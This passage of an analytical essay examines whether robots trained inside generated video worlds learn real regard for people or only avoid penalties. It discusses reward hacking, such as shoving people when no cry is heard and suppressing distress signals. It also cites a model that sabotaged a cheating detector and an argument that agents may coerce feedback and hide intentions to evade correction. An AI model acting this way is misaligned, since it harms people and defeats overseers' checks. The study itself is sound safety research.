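The robot's best policy is to shove her when nobody can hear. It can learn this by trial and error without understanding what a cry means. It could learn in the same way to approach people from behind or to choose people who are alone.

The robot might also suppress distress it did not cause. If a lost child's crying draws a crowd that blocks the hall, the robot gains by keeping the child quiet or out of sight.

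The robot may not even need an announcement in a generated world. Google DeepMind lists audio accuracy among Genie 4's limitations. If the model tends to leave out the cry after a certain kind of collision, training will favour collisions of that kind.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether agents learn to suppress signs of distress in generated people. The nearest evidence comes from two cases, neither involving distress, in which optimisation affected the means of detecting a problem. Seo and colleagues warn that StressDream can raise the vision-language model's score without meaningfully changing the film. Anthropic's model that learned to cheat on programming tests also sometimes tried to sabotage a tool for detecting cheating.

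A designer can reduce the incentive by making the consequences depend on the injury instead of the cry. A colleague might find the woman later, or a doctor might report how she was hurt. If someone finds out with probability d even when nobody hears her, shoving her during an announcement is worth 2 − 10d, which is negative once d exceeds 0.2.

With a record like the one Zhang and colleagues use, the rules can detect an injury directly from the record, even if the injured person is silenced. But this works only for harms that the record includes. If it includes broken bones but not fear, the robot can frighten people without consequence.

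### Habits that outlast their reasons

Practice in a generated world may still build useful habits. Aristotle argues in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people become just by doing just things, and parents teach children to take turns long before the children understand why they should. A robot that has practised restraint with thousands of generated people may likewise show restraint with real ones, even if it learned to do so for selfish reasons.

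Varied consequences help most when the robot can't tell in advance who will matter to it. Suppose that a share s of passengers can give the help worth 10, that the robot would need it after 5 steps, and that helpful passengers look like everyone else. Restraint towards any passenger then pays if

s × 5.90 > 3

that is, if s is above about 0.51. If 60 per cent of passengers can help, the other 40 per cent are protected too. Gigaflow's randomly inattentive drivers encourage caution towards all traffic in a similar way, but no comparable test with generated people is known.

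Passengers are less protected as the robot learns to tell them apart. If only people in station uniform open lifts, the robot can be polite to staff and shove everyone else. A designer would therefore need to ensure that the robot can't predict from appearance who will help it, who will remember how it behaved, or who is connected to other people. In Aristotle's account, a just person also has to choose just acts for their own sake, and varying the consequences gives the robot no reason to do that.

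Whether the habit survives in a real station depends partly on whether the robot keeps learning there. If its policy is fixed after training, it may go on treating strangers well even though this gains it nothing. If it keeps learning from the same reward, the habit would tend to disappear, because most real passengers never get a chance to refuse the robot anything. To teach restraint, the generated station had to contain more people who remember and retaliate than a real station does.

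## What must come from the reward or from earlier training?

To make restraint last where it no longer benefits the robot, a designer can change the reward so that training penalizes the robot for harm or rewards it for people's welfare. The designer can also rely on what the robot learned before it entered the generated station, above all from human writing and demonstrations. In either case, someone has to decide what counts as bad for the woman with the suitcase.

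### A budget for harm

The simplest change is a fixed penalty for each contact, but the designer has to guess its size. If it is too small, the robot drives at people, and if it is too large, the robot may never cross the hall. *Constrained reinforcement learning* replaces the guess with a limit. It keeps separate totals for reward and cost, and looks for the policy π that will

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ b

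Here J_R is the expected total reward, J_C is the expected total cost, such as the number of contacts, and b is the budget. Many algorithms combine the two totals into one score:

J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − b)

The *Lagrange multiplier* λ is the penalty per contact, and it can't fall below zero. The designer sets a limit on contacts, and the algorithm raises λ when the policy exceeds that limit and lowers it when the policy stays within it. Training therefore finds the penalty that enforces the limit.

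In *SafeDreamer*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) applied this method to an agent with a world model that predicts costs as well as observations and rewards. On five camera-based tasks, simulated robots had to reach a goal without hitting objects. One version of SafeDreamer earned about as much reward as earlier world-model agents but had 94.3 per cent lower costs. Later research, including *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), also combines world models with cost limits.

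*SafeDojo* (2026) is closer to the station robot's situation, because its policy improves by trial and error entirely inside a video world model. The policy controls a robot arm that has to avoid obstacles. It makes 16 attempts from each starting scene, and two networks grade them. One looks at the generated frames and estimates whether the task is succeeding. The other, called the safety head, estimates the chance of touching an obstacle at each step. The price of contact then changes by

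0.05 × (average cost − 0.2)

so an average cost of 0.6 raises it by 0.02 per round.

In simulated tasks with obstacles near the target object, SafeDojo's rate of completing the task without a collision was 8.25 percentage points higher than the strongest competitor's. When the obstacles were in positions it had not trained on, SafeDojo performed about as well as the best method without a world model. It had the best average results on five tasks with a real robot arm.

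The safety head could help with collisions missing from the generated film because it uses the model's internal summary of the scene just before the next eight steps, together with the movements the policy proposes, rather than the film of those steps. It learned what leads to contact from 1,500 simulated attempts, half of which included a collision. A similar network could penalize the station robot for driving at the woman even if the film then showed her gliding aside. But the next summary depends on what the model has just generated, so if she has vanished by then, the network can no longer detect that she is in danger.

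If the count of contacts comes from the film alone, the robot can stay within its budget in the generated world and far exceed it in reality. Suppose the designer allows 5 contacts per 100 encounters. As before, driving on has a 50 per cent chance of contact and the detour takes 3 seconds. The penalty per contact settles where both choices are equally good, and the robot drives on just often enough to use up the budget.

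| Share of contacts shown | Price per contact | Encounters in which the robot drives on | Contacts on film per 100 encounters | Real contacts per 100 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 seconds | 10% | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 12 seconds | 20% | 5 | 10 |
| 20% | 30 seconds | 50% | 5 | 25 |
| 5% | 0 | 100% | 2.5 | 50 |

The adjustable penalty does better than the fixed 20-second penalty when the model shows a fifth of contacts, because it rises to 30 seconds. When the model shows only a twentieth, the robot can drive at everyone and still stay within its contact limit in the model, so the penalty falls to zero. One version of SafeDreamer avoids this problem by adjusting the penalty according to safety violations in the agent's actual environment. For a station robot, that would mean counting collisions with real passengers.

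The budget is also an average, so a robot could avoid most people entirely, regularly hit those who walk slowly, and still stay within 5 contacts per 100 encounters. The formal framework allows several separate limits, so a designer could set one for contacts with slow walkers if the system can recognise them.

Even if every contact is counted correctly, the robot has no reason to make fewer contacts than the limit allows. If it does, the penalty for contact falls until hitting people is worthwhile again. Someone who cared about the other passengers would try to avoid every collision, even with a limit of five.

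### Rewards that count someone else

A designer can instead add the other person's welfare to the robot's reward. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, do this with *value functions*. A value function V gives the total reward that someone can expect from a particular state onwards. The acting agent receives its ordinary reward, multiplied by α₁, throughout the attempt. When the attempt ends in state s′, it also receives

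γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′)

The sum averages over the value functions that other people might have, weighting each by its probability P(V). The "caring coefficient" α₂ determines how much other people's prospects count. If α₂ is zero, the agent considers only itself.

The team tested the idea in a small grid world where agents collect materials and build boxes in a factory that has only one key. In one experiment, two agents work at the same time, and the first can prevent the second from finishing by leaving with the key. In this version, the first agent receives a share of the second agent's reward as they work, instead of a reward at the end.

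| Weight on the second agent's reward | First agent's total | Second agent's total | What the first agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.011 | −24 | −123 | Leaves with the key |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | Returns the key on its way out |
| More than 1 | −33 | −25 | Lets the second agent use the key first |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so returning it is worthwhile once the weight on the second agent's points exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. The first agent loses 8 more points by waiting and saves the second agent 8, so waiting is worthwhile only if the weight exceeds 1.

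The second agent follows a fixed script and can't punish or reward the first, so the first agent returns the key only because the second agent's result counts toward its own reward. A station robot with such a reward would take the woman's interests into account.

The formula also determines what kind of consideration the robot shows. With the average above, it earns reward for improving people's prospects, so it might hold a lift for someone. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also propose replacing V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The robot then loses reward for leaving someone worse off but gains nothing for leaving them better off. Another version counts only the worst of the possible value functions, to guard against rare disasters.

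Caring about one person can make another worse off. In one example, an agent's shortest route crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 points whenever someone walks through. If the agent gives the owner a weight of 1, it goes around. If it gives the owner a weight of 10, it spends 50 points on a fence, which forces a third agent to take the longer route too.

The timing of the reward can also create a loophole. If the robot is penalized for the woman's injury only when its attempt ends, it may avoid the penalty by never finishing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that the best policy will finish if some policy is certain to finish, every step has a negative reward, and later rewards count as much as immediate ones. With a discount factor below 1, the final penalty counts for less the longer the robot delays.

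### Where her values come from

These formulas require information about what other people value. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues assume the agent already has a probability distribution over value functions, and say they have not addressed how to obtain a realistic one. A researcher could look for evidence of a real passenger's goals, but a generated passenger has no goals of her own, so a person or a program has to supply them.

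One solution is to use the robot's own values. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, have an agent imagine changing places with someone else. The agent learns a function Q that estimates the future reward of each action in each state. It then trains a second function towards the target

β × (own value) + (1 − β) × γ × max Q(state with places swapped)

The last part is the reward the agent would expect if it were in the other's position and took the best action. β is the agent's selfishness. At 1, the agent considers only itself, and at 0, only its estimate of the other's interests.

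In the first experiment, a robot shares a grid with a cat and earns 1 point for each step it survives. Either can harm the other in a collision, depending on their positions. Selfish robots harm the cat more often, because doing so removes the only danger. Less selfish robots learn more slowly but eventually survive without harming the cat. A robot with an ordinary penalty of 100 points for harming the cat also learns to avoid harming it.

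In the second experiment, a robot and a human figure collect batteries. The first battery is worth 1 point to its collector, the second 0.9, and so on. A robot with a selfishness of 0.5 divides the batteries most equally. At 1 it hoards them, and at 0.25 it takes fewer than the human figure.

The cat and the human figure both move at random and, like a generated woman, have no goals. The robot still learns to spare the cat and share with the human figure. An agent can therefore learn considerate behaviour towards figures that have no interests, if its designers supply a substitute for those interests. Whether the behaviour would suit real people depends on how closely the substitute matches their interests.

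The station robot's own values would be a poor match for the woman's. Its goal is to reach platform 4 quickly, so if it shoved her three metres towards platform 4, the swap would count this as a favour, even if she was walking to the exit. The swap would also miss her broken wrist unless the robot had learned to avoid similar damage to itself. Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge this kind of mismatch, giving the example of a robot rewarded for plugging itself into a wall, which would do nothing for a cat. They suggest counting only harms that most bodies share, or letting the other party signal when the agent has misjudged it.

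They also programmed the swap by hand, and the agent could make it even when the cat was out of sight. They suggest that a world model might eventually generate the swapped scene. A video model could perhaps show the station from the woman's position, but the frames would not show what she wanted.

*EMOTE* (2023) instead infers the other agent's reward from its behaviour (*inverse reinforcement learning*), then trains the learner on a weighted average of its own reward and the inferred one. This could correct some of the robot's false assumptions when the people are real, but when they are generated, it could turn errors in the film into false beliefs about what people want. For example, if the model makes the woman drift smoothly out of the robot's way, the simplest explanation is that she wanted to move.

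A designer could avoid having to infer the simulated woman's values by writing them into the world's hidden record, for example that she wants to catch the 16:05 train and that a fall is much worse for her than a delay. The robot's reward could then depend on the record, whatever the film showed, but it would cover only the interests that the record included.

### Asking real people

Real people can supply some of the missing information. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that AI agents should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. Silver and Sutton object to rewards based on "human prejudgement", where an expert rates an action without seeing its effects. They prefer *grounded* rewards, which measure those effects, such as students' exam results for an AI teaching assistant. A user's report of how painful a headache is can also be a grounded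 reward.

Their proposal has two levels. A neural network turns signals from the environment into a reward that suits the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. Feedback on the user's satisfaction then adjusts the network, changing which signals count and how much. A little human feedback could thus guide a large amount of independent learning.

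The best argument for this approach is that people know things about their own welfare that others can't easily see. A judge watching a near miss in the station might record no harm, but the woman could report that it frightened her or made her miss her train. Designers also wouldn't have to foresee every harm. Silver and Sutton expect agents to recognise when their behaviour is distressing people and change it, and they expect people to correct faulty rewards gradually. Silver and Sutton accept that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

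In a generated world, however, these signals don't come from real people. If the woman complains of pain, the model has only predicted that a complaint is likely. Developers would have to train the reward network on real people's reports and then use it to score generated encounters. Those encounters would be a different kind of data from the network's training data, and nobody in the generated station could correct its mistakes.

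Steven Byrnes, who researches how to make reinforcement learning agents care about human welfare, argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that the proposal would fail even with real people. His first objection is that an agent can earn a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. It could raise a user's step count by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker, or reduce signs of distress by coercing people. The station robot that waits for a loud announcement before shoving the woman is a milder example.

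Byrnes doubts that the second level solves this. If every available combination of signals rewards some dangerous behaviour, a better way of choosing among them doesn't help. Feedback is itself a signal that the agent can manipulate, for example by forcing the user to say that everything is fine.

Byrnes also argues that understanding people doesn't make an agent care about them. Suppose someone sees Ahmed queueing for ice cream. The observer learns what Ahmed wants and how to get ice cream, but this gives the observer no reason to want Ahmed to have any. Most people would have some concern for Ahmed anyway, which Byrnes attributes to innate social drives that a reinforcement learning agent lacks unless someone builds them in. He therefore expects such an agent to be callously indifferent by default and to cooperate only while this serves its goals.

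Silver and Sutton's best reply is that people don't have to design a perfect reward at the start, because they can watch the agent and correct it. Byrnes agrees that such correction works today, but he expects it to fail once an agent can foresee it and plan around it, perhaps by hiding its intentions. The dispute is largely about whether human correction will keep working as agents become more capable.

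Silver and Sutton's approach looks promising for a station robot with little ability to plan around its operators. Passengers could complain, and the operators could stop the robot and change its reward. But even a simple learner could find ways to prevent complaints.

Byrnes's prediction of callousness is less certain than his criticism of particular rewards. In the comments on his post, one reader suggests that reinforcement learning might produce an agent with a collection of attractions and aversions, rather than one that plans to maximise reward. Byrnes replies that his argument doesn't depend on the difference, since an agent could be callous simply because callousness seemed right to it. He also thinks that some reward and training environment could probably produce a very capable and compassionate agent, much as human brains can produce compassionate people, but that nobody yet knows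 how to specify that reward and environment.

### Norms from human data

Byrnes makes an exception for today's language models. They first learn to predict human text, and those predictions later become their output, so they can acquire human habits without a reward for them. A model trained on many accounts of people apologising after bumping into someone is likely to write an apology in the same situation.

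Watching people affects a robot's movements less directly. Predicting how a passenger will step aside is different from sending a command to the robot's own wheels. A video world model may learn from millions of polite encounters without making the agent inside it any more polite. Human behaviour carries over more directly when the recordings include actions the machine can copy, such as the driving paths Goff and colleagues used.

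Developers can also write the norms down as rules. Google DeepMind's AutoRT (2024) used a *robot constitution*, a list of rules in a language model's instructions. The system looked for possible tasks in office buildings, and the language model checked them against the rules before a robot attempted them. Some rules drew on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, such as the one against injuring people. Others prohibited tasks involving people, animals or sharp objects. Google DeepMind added force limits and human supervisors with off switches, because the written rules could not guarantee safety.

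The rule against tasks involving people leads robots to avoid people, and a robot in a crowded station could hardly follow it. More detailed rules may help. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Pierre Sermanet and colleagues (2025) had models draft rules from sources that included hospital injury reports, then amend the rules to handle exceptions. The best generated rules matched human judgements more often than handwritten ones did.

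A constitution of this kind applies to the plan, while another part of the robot usually chooses the movements. The plan "Take this case to platform 4" breaks no rule, but the robot might still push through people on the way. In a generated station, a rule against injuring human beings doesn't strictly apply to a generated woman, so a model could shove her without breaking it. If designers want the same habits in real and generated stations, the rules also have to cover figures that only look like people.

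Developers could use the rules in training by giving them to a model that scores the generated film. A typical task scorer checks only whether the robot reached the platform, but this model could also check whether the robot treated everyone acceptably. This would partly answer Byrnes's point in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that designers write reward functions in code, not in natural language. In an earlier post, however, he had already argued that putting a learned judge inside the reward changes how the agent can exploit it but doesn't remove the problem.

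A judge that sees only the film also misses whatever the film leaves out. It might be better to ask the judge what would probably happen to a real person if the robot carried out its command in the scene as it stood. The judge could then use its own knowledge of falls and injuries, as SafeDojo's safety head uses what it learned from simulated collisions. There is no known published test of such a judge with generated people.

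### What long training leaves

Reinforcement learning can wear away norms that a robot brought from earlier training. One defence is to penalise the policy for moving too far from its original behaviour. For a single decision, the best policy under the usual form of this penalty is

P(action) ∝ P₀(action) × e^(R(action) / κ)

P₀ is the original probability of the action, R is its reward, and κ is the strength of the penalty. In the earlier example, driving at people earned 0.76 and waiting earned 0.60. Suppose the robot's original policy drives at people once in 1,000 encounters.

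| Strength of the penalty (κ) | How often the robot drives at people after training |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.5% |
| 0.05 | 2.4% |
| 0.02 | 75% |
| 0.01 | More than 99.9% |

So a small reward for shoving can overcome a strong initial reluctance, unless the penalty is strong enough. But a strong penalty also preserves bad habits, such as any the agent learned from combat games, and makes the task harder to learn.

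*SafeDojo* includes this penalty in its formula but sets its strength to zero. The team relied instead on *clipping*, which discourages large changes in a single update. Clipping compares each new policy only with the one just before it, so it doesn't limit the total change over many updates. If each update cut the probability of waiting by a fifth, ten updates would reduce it from 90 per cent to about 10 per cent.

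Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning preserves much of what a model knew. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal compared it with training on supplied examples, using language models and a robot policy. For the same improvement on a new task, reinforcement learning caused less loss of earlier abilities. The loss depended on how far the model's behaviour on the new task had moved from the original. They did not measure whether a model still acts on what it recognises.

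The evidence on conduct is less reassuring. The models trained by Anthropic and by Jose and Stastny had all learned from a lot of human text, yet learning to cheat on programming tests still led to wider misconduct. But those models earned reward for cheating, so the results don't show that ordinary navigation training would cause similar misconduct.

A designer can protect some norms by keeping them in a separate system that reinforcement learning doesn't update, such as a model that checks the robot's commands against a constitution. If the robot trains with the checker on, it could still learn which harmful commands the checker lets through. Adding the checker only after training avoids this, but then the robot may enter the station with a strong habit of driving at people, which the checker would have to block every time.

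## How can one test for regard rather than avoidance?

When a robot goes around a woman with a suitcase, its route alone can't show whether it is protecting her or its score. Avoidance should weaken when the penalty for contact is removed, while regard should remain because it depends on what happens to her. A tester can therefore change either the penalty or the effect on her while holding the other fixed.

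Four tests follow from this idea. No published study appears to have run them on generated people.

| Test | What the tester varies | What stays fixed | What would count as evidence of regard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Whether a woman or a dummy is in the way | Size, path, speed and the cost of contact to the robot | The robot accepts a longer detour for the woman |
| Unpenalised harm | Whether contact costs the robot anything | The woman, her path and the harm she would suffer | The robot still goes around her when contact is free |
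| Hidden harm | Whether the scorer can detect the harm | The harm, and what the robot itself can see | The robot is equally careful in both cases |
| Costly help | Whether she needs help | The instruction, the reward and the time that helping takes | The robot gives up time for her, and does so more often when she needs it more |

Every result in the last column could have another cause, so much depends on how the tester sets up the comparison.

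### Replacing her with a dummy

The dummy has to move exactly as the woman does, or the robot may have a practical reason to treat them differently. This is hard to arrange in a generated world, because the world model predicts how each figure moves and may show the woman stepping aside while the dummy stands still. The tester could fix both paths in advance, as Waymo's engineers can for road users in their simulator, or use an ordinary simulator.

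The robot also has to notice that the dummy is a dummy. *ReactHuman* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) tested seven vision-language models on scenes containing disguised objects, such as a ceiling panel made of foam. The objects' motion revealed the disguise, but no model questioned an object's material or weight in any of 280 decisions. The models dodged the harmless foam panels in 49 of 56 decisions. A robot that relies this much on appearance would probably mistake a lifelike dummy for a person, and equal detours around the dummy and a real person would then reveal nothing about regard. The dummy should therefore have visible wheels and no face, and the tester should check separately that the robot can tell it from a person.

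### Making contact free

Switching off the penalty during a test doesn't affect a robot that has finished training, because its policy receives frames, not rewards. Retraining the robot without the penalty could erode the regard that the test is meant to measure.

One way around this is to teach the robot, using only dummies, that contact has no penalty in a particular place. Suppose contact with a woman in the station hall brings the same penalty and delay as contact with a dummy. In a freight tunnel, the robot meets only dummies, contact brings no penalty or delay, and the robot learns to push through. The tester then stops the training and puts a woman in the tunnel. A robot that treats her as one more obstacle should push past her too. If it goes around her, it has responded to something specific to people, although it may simply be unsure whether contact with them is also penalty-free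 there.

### Hiding the harm

The harm can also happen after scoring ends. On its shortest route to the platform, the robot might brush against a stack of luggage that topples onto the woman ten seconds after the robot arrives and scoring stops. In a second version, the stack topples immediately and the robot loses reward. The robot's cameras show an unstable stack in both versions, so a robot that is careful only in the second is protecting its score.

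Equal care in both versions could mean that the robot hasn't learned when the scoring stops. The tester therefore needs a control in which nobody can get hurt, such as a fragile display that reduces the robot's reward if it falls during the attempt. If the robot lets the display fall after the scoring stops but still protects the woman from the luggage, avoidance would be a poor explanation for its care.

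In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built delayed danger into RoboRisk, a benchmark for robot arms controlled by large AI models. In one task, the robot moves a pan that is being heated, and in the next round a person asks it to put the pan in their hands. The evaluators judge the whole sequence, so the task tests whether the robot remembers that the pan may be hot. It would become a hidden-harm test if the robot had learned that nobody scores the second round.

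### Help that nobody asked for

Suppose the woman's suitcase slips from her hand and rolls towards the platform edge. The robot can stop it but loses 5 seconds by doing so. The robot was never going to touch her, so avoiding contact gives it no reason to act. The tester can vary how much she stands to lose, whether the case belongs to anyone and how long helping takes. In Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' factory, the agent that gave up a point to return the key helped in this way.

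The closest existing evaluation may be IS-Bench, a set of household tasks. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) describes IS-Bench's instructions as neutral, with hazards that emerge only during the task. The agent has to deal with them unprompted and still finish the task. But the benchmark requires removing the hazards, so an agent can do it without any regard for the residents. A test of whether an agent will help at a disadvantage to itself would have to give it nothing for helping.

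Testing whether a robot helps people is also useful because a robot that always backs away could pass many avoidance tests without ever helping anyone. In *ReactHuman*, six of the seven models tended to retreat whatever the scene, and they did much better when they should have dodged an object than when they should have caught it.

### The longest detour

The tester can quantify the substitution test by measuring how much time the robot will give up. The tester blocks the direct route with the woman or the dummy, then lengthens the detour one second at a time, running 100 attempts at each length. The result is the longest detour the robot takes in at least half of the attempts.

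The figures in this example are invented. Driving on leads to contact half the time, and each contact in the hall adds 12 seconds of penalty and delay for the robot. Avoiding contact there therefore saves it 0.5 × 12 = 6 seconds on average. In the tunnel, contact adds no penalty or delay.

| Robot | Woman in the hall | Dummy in the hall | Woman in the tunnel | Dummy in the tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
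| A | 6 s | 6 s | 0 s | 0 s |
| B | 9 s | 6 s | 0 s | 0 s |
| C | 9 s | 6 s | 3 s | 0 s |

Robot A treats the woman as an obstacle. Robot B gives her 3 extra seconds in the hall but none in the tunnel. Its apparent regard in the hall probably came from expecting a larger penalty for contact with a person, perhaps because earlier training set that penalty at 18 seconds. Robot C still gives up 3 seconds for her when contact carries no penalty. Since half of the encounters would lead to contact, it behaves as if each contact with her were 6 seconds worse than the same contact with a dummy.

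Robot C gives up 3 seconds for the woman, but that doesn't show why. It may only have a habit from pretraining of giving human shapes more room. The tester could test this by keeping the human shape and varying the likely injury, for example with someone in thick protective padding, the same woman, and an old man with a walking stick. Detours of 1, 3 and 7 seconds, respectively, would suggest that the injury matters to the robot, while 3 seconds for each would suggest a habit. Even detours of 1, 3 and 7 seconds could come from a learned rule about people who look frail.

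A difference of zero is also ambiguous. The robot may have no regard for people, may not have noticed the dummy, or may be so cautious that it takes every available detour in both cases. Small differences may be due to chance, because a measured share of 50 per cent from 100 attempts has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The test also measures only collisions, so it doesn't cover harm without contact.

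### Answers, plans and movements

Existing evaluations measure related abilities, and some involve danger to people. The most relevant to generated worlds is DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025). The team trained the video model Veo 2 further on robot recordings. Given the first images from a robot's four cameras and the robot's planned poses, the model generates what the cameras would show.

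The team tested eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tabletop tasks, in 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People judged whether each eight-second video showed success. Across the whole study, the team ran more than 1,600 real trials for comparison. The video model ranked the policies accurately, but in ordinary tasks it predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved, whereas other models have tended to overestimate success.

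For the safety tests, the team used an image editor to add hazards to the starting picture. They kept only scenarios where judging what was safe required both the picture and the instruction. When told to grab a red block quickly, the robot reached for it and touched a human hand. When told to close a laptop, it closed it with scissors still inside. The team then repeated these scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour. They published examples but no rates, so the study shows that the method can find dangerous behaviour, but not how often it fails to.

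A substitution test could use the same image editor to replace the human hand with a wooden one in the same position. If the robot touched both equally often, it would be treating the human hand as an object on the table.

DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks mostly test judgement in words. The first, from *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, covers common-sense rules, such as not pointing a knife at a person. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents the second, ASIMOV-2.0, which draws on hospital injury reports and safety standards. Its three parts are written descriptions of injuries, images that test physical limits, and generated videos of people getting hurt. In a sample question in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the model has to judge how severe the most likely injury would be.

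Eide and Holt (2026) report in *ARC*, a company preprint without peer review, that every leading model violated at least 30 per cent of the physical constraints in ASIMOV-2.0. Even a low violation rate would show only that a model can identify what injures people.

The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out with Gemini Robotics 2 on July 30, 2026. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), it tests whether the model that directs a robot refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a human for help when unsure. These decisions affect how the robot moves, so they are closer to action than quiz answers are. Parada's announcement gives no scores for them.

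A separate DeepMind benchmark tests awareness of nearby people. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the new model stops a humanoid robot when someone is close and resumes once the area is clear. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) describes a similar rule that limits the robot to 30 per cent of its speed when a person is less than a metre away. Such rules protect people well, but they are purely avoidance, because only distance matters. The robot would respond in the same way to a person who has fallen and needs help as to one who is standing in its way.

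In *ReactHuman*, Li and colleagues tested movement by simulating household accidents, such as a plate sliding off a counter, and freezing the simulation after about 0.6 seconds. The model then had to plan where a humanoid robot should walk and put its hands, and the simulated robot carried out the plan. A program classified the planned movement as catching, dodging or staying still, so a model couldn't pass by describing the right action. Even when models correctly chose to catch an object, which would have been enough to pass a written test, the robot's hands ended up a median of 0.48 metres from where the object arrived.

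Li and colleagues summarise the results of 306 scenes by saying that models mishandle roughly one hazard in three. That matches the rate in scenes where the robot should have dodged. In those scenes, 35.9 per cent of decisions broke a safety rule, mostly because the robot didn't move. Across all scenes, the rate was 19.2 per cent. In every case the object is heading for the robot, and the scoring doesn't consider bystanders. A robot that jumped clear of a toppling wardrobe would get full marks even if a child were standing behind the robot.

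Two benchmarks from November 2026 include people more directly. RoboRisk has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical robot, including moving a cleaver around a human arm. Its six models had harm rates from 9.06 to 76.92 per cent, where harm includes damage to objects and near misses such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,632 tasks based on generated scenes, which they answered in words. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, chose the right type of response, identified the risk and proposed a workable next step in 56.1 per cent of single-image tasks and 61.5 per cent of image sequences.

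| Evaluation | Who could be hurt | What the evaluators score |
|---|---|---|
| Veo simulator | A person near the gripper, in some safety scenes | Movements in a generated film |
| ASIMOV-2.0 | People in injury reports and videos | Answers |
| ASIMOV-Agentic | Not specified in the announcement | Tool calls, predictions and requests for help |
| *ReactHuman* | The robot | A movement plan |
| RoboRisk | People in some tasks, objects in others | Movements in a physics engine or on a real robot |
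| *EmbodiSafety* | People in some scenes, objects in others | Answers |

Cui and colleagues also show why good answers and caution are weak evidence of regard. In image sequences where a task needed extra precautions, GPT-6 Astra sometimes chose the right type of response and identified the risk, but in 27.1 per cent of those cases the handling it proposed was unworkable. Two small models that the team trained for safety intervened in every sequence that called for it, but also in 71.9 per cent of the safe ones. Task success is weak evidence too. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that, on the SafeVLA-Bench benchmark, robot policies with success rates above 90 per cent were still unsafe in 18 to 28 per cent of episodes.

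### A test with the same gaps as the training

An agent that injures people will pass a test in a world model that leaves out injuries, because the evaluators see nobody hurt. Running the test more often doesn't help. If 300 encounters show no contact, evaluators can be 95 per cent confident that the contact rate in the model is below about 1 per cent. But if the model shows only one in ten of the contacts that would really occur, the real rate could be as high as 10 per cent.

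The problem is worse when the agent has trained in the same model and learned to exploit its gaps. The earlier robot hit the woman half the time, but it had found the one approach out of ten for which the model showed only 10 per cent of contacts. An evaluator who checked the model on randomly chosen approaches would find that it shows 82 per cent of contacts, and would expect to see about 41 contacts in 100 encounters with a robot that drives at everyone. The test of the trained robot shows 5, although in reality there would be 50.

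The Veo study is partly protected against this because the team compared Veo's films with real trials, and the policies it tested had learned from real demonstrations. But the developers had removed unsafe content from Veo's original training data, which may make it worse at predicting injuries. The team also lists close physical contact as a weakness, and in one film an object appears from nowhere while the gripper handles another. The team repeated the dangerous scenes with props and confirmed dangers that the films had shown. To find dangers that the films had missed, it would have to repeat scenes that looked safe.

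Generated scenes are less of a problem when the video generator isn't used to predict the outcome. Cui and colleagues wrote each hazard into the prompt and used the generator to draw it. AI and human reviewers checked the pictures and the answers, and removed 65 of the 1,697 candidate tasks. This method works for questions about a given scene, but it can't show what an agent's own action would cause.

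### Checks from outside the model

A physics engine calculates contact from the shapes and positions of bodies, so it won't omit a collision because collisions were rare in recorded footage. An evaluator could record the robot's commands in a generated station, rebuild the scene in a physics engine with a body of the woman's size, and replay the commands. Rebuilding the scene would require estimating distances from pictures, and someone would still have to decide how she reacts. Physics engines also simulate people and soft materials poorly, as the Gemini Robotics Team points out, and the one in *ReactHuman* doesn't model bending or shattering. They are better for determining whether the robot hits her, and how fast, than for determining how the impact affects her.

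An automated judge that rates how well a film obeys physics is a weaker check. Under the criteria of Baraldi and colleagues, a generated scene should show the effects of any direct collision. A film in which the woman glides out of the way has no collision, so it can fully meet that standard.

Accident records supply cases with known outcomes. Evaluators can start the world model just before a recorded collision and count how often it shows one, as the Wisconsin researchers did with dashcam videos. This estimates the share of contacts it shows, which they need to correct a contact rate measured in the model. They can also use hospital reports, like those behind ASIMOV-2.0, to identify which injuries to look for. But minor harms and near misses often leave no record, and few records will involve a robot in a station.

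Staged trials put the real robot in front of a dummy, so the physics is real and nobody gets hurt. Their results apply to people only if the robot treats the dummy as it would a person. A robot that avoids everything will pass whether or not it has any regard for people. A robot with regard for people may recognise the dummy, drive into it to save time and fail a trial it would have passed with a person. The substitution test can therefore also check the staged trial, because it measures how differently the robot treats dummies and people.

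### When the agent recognises a test

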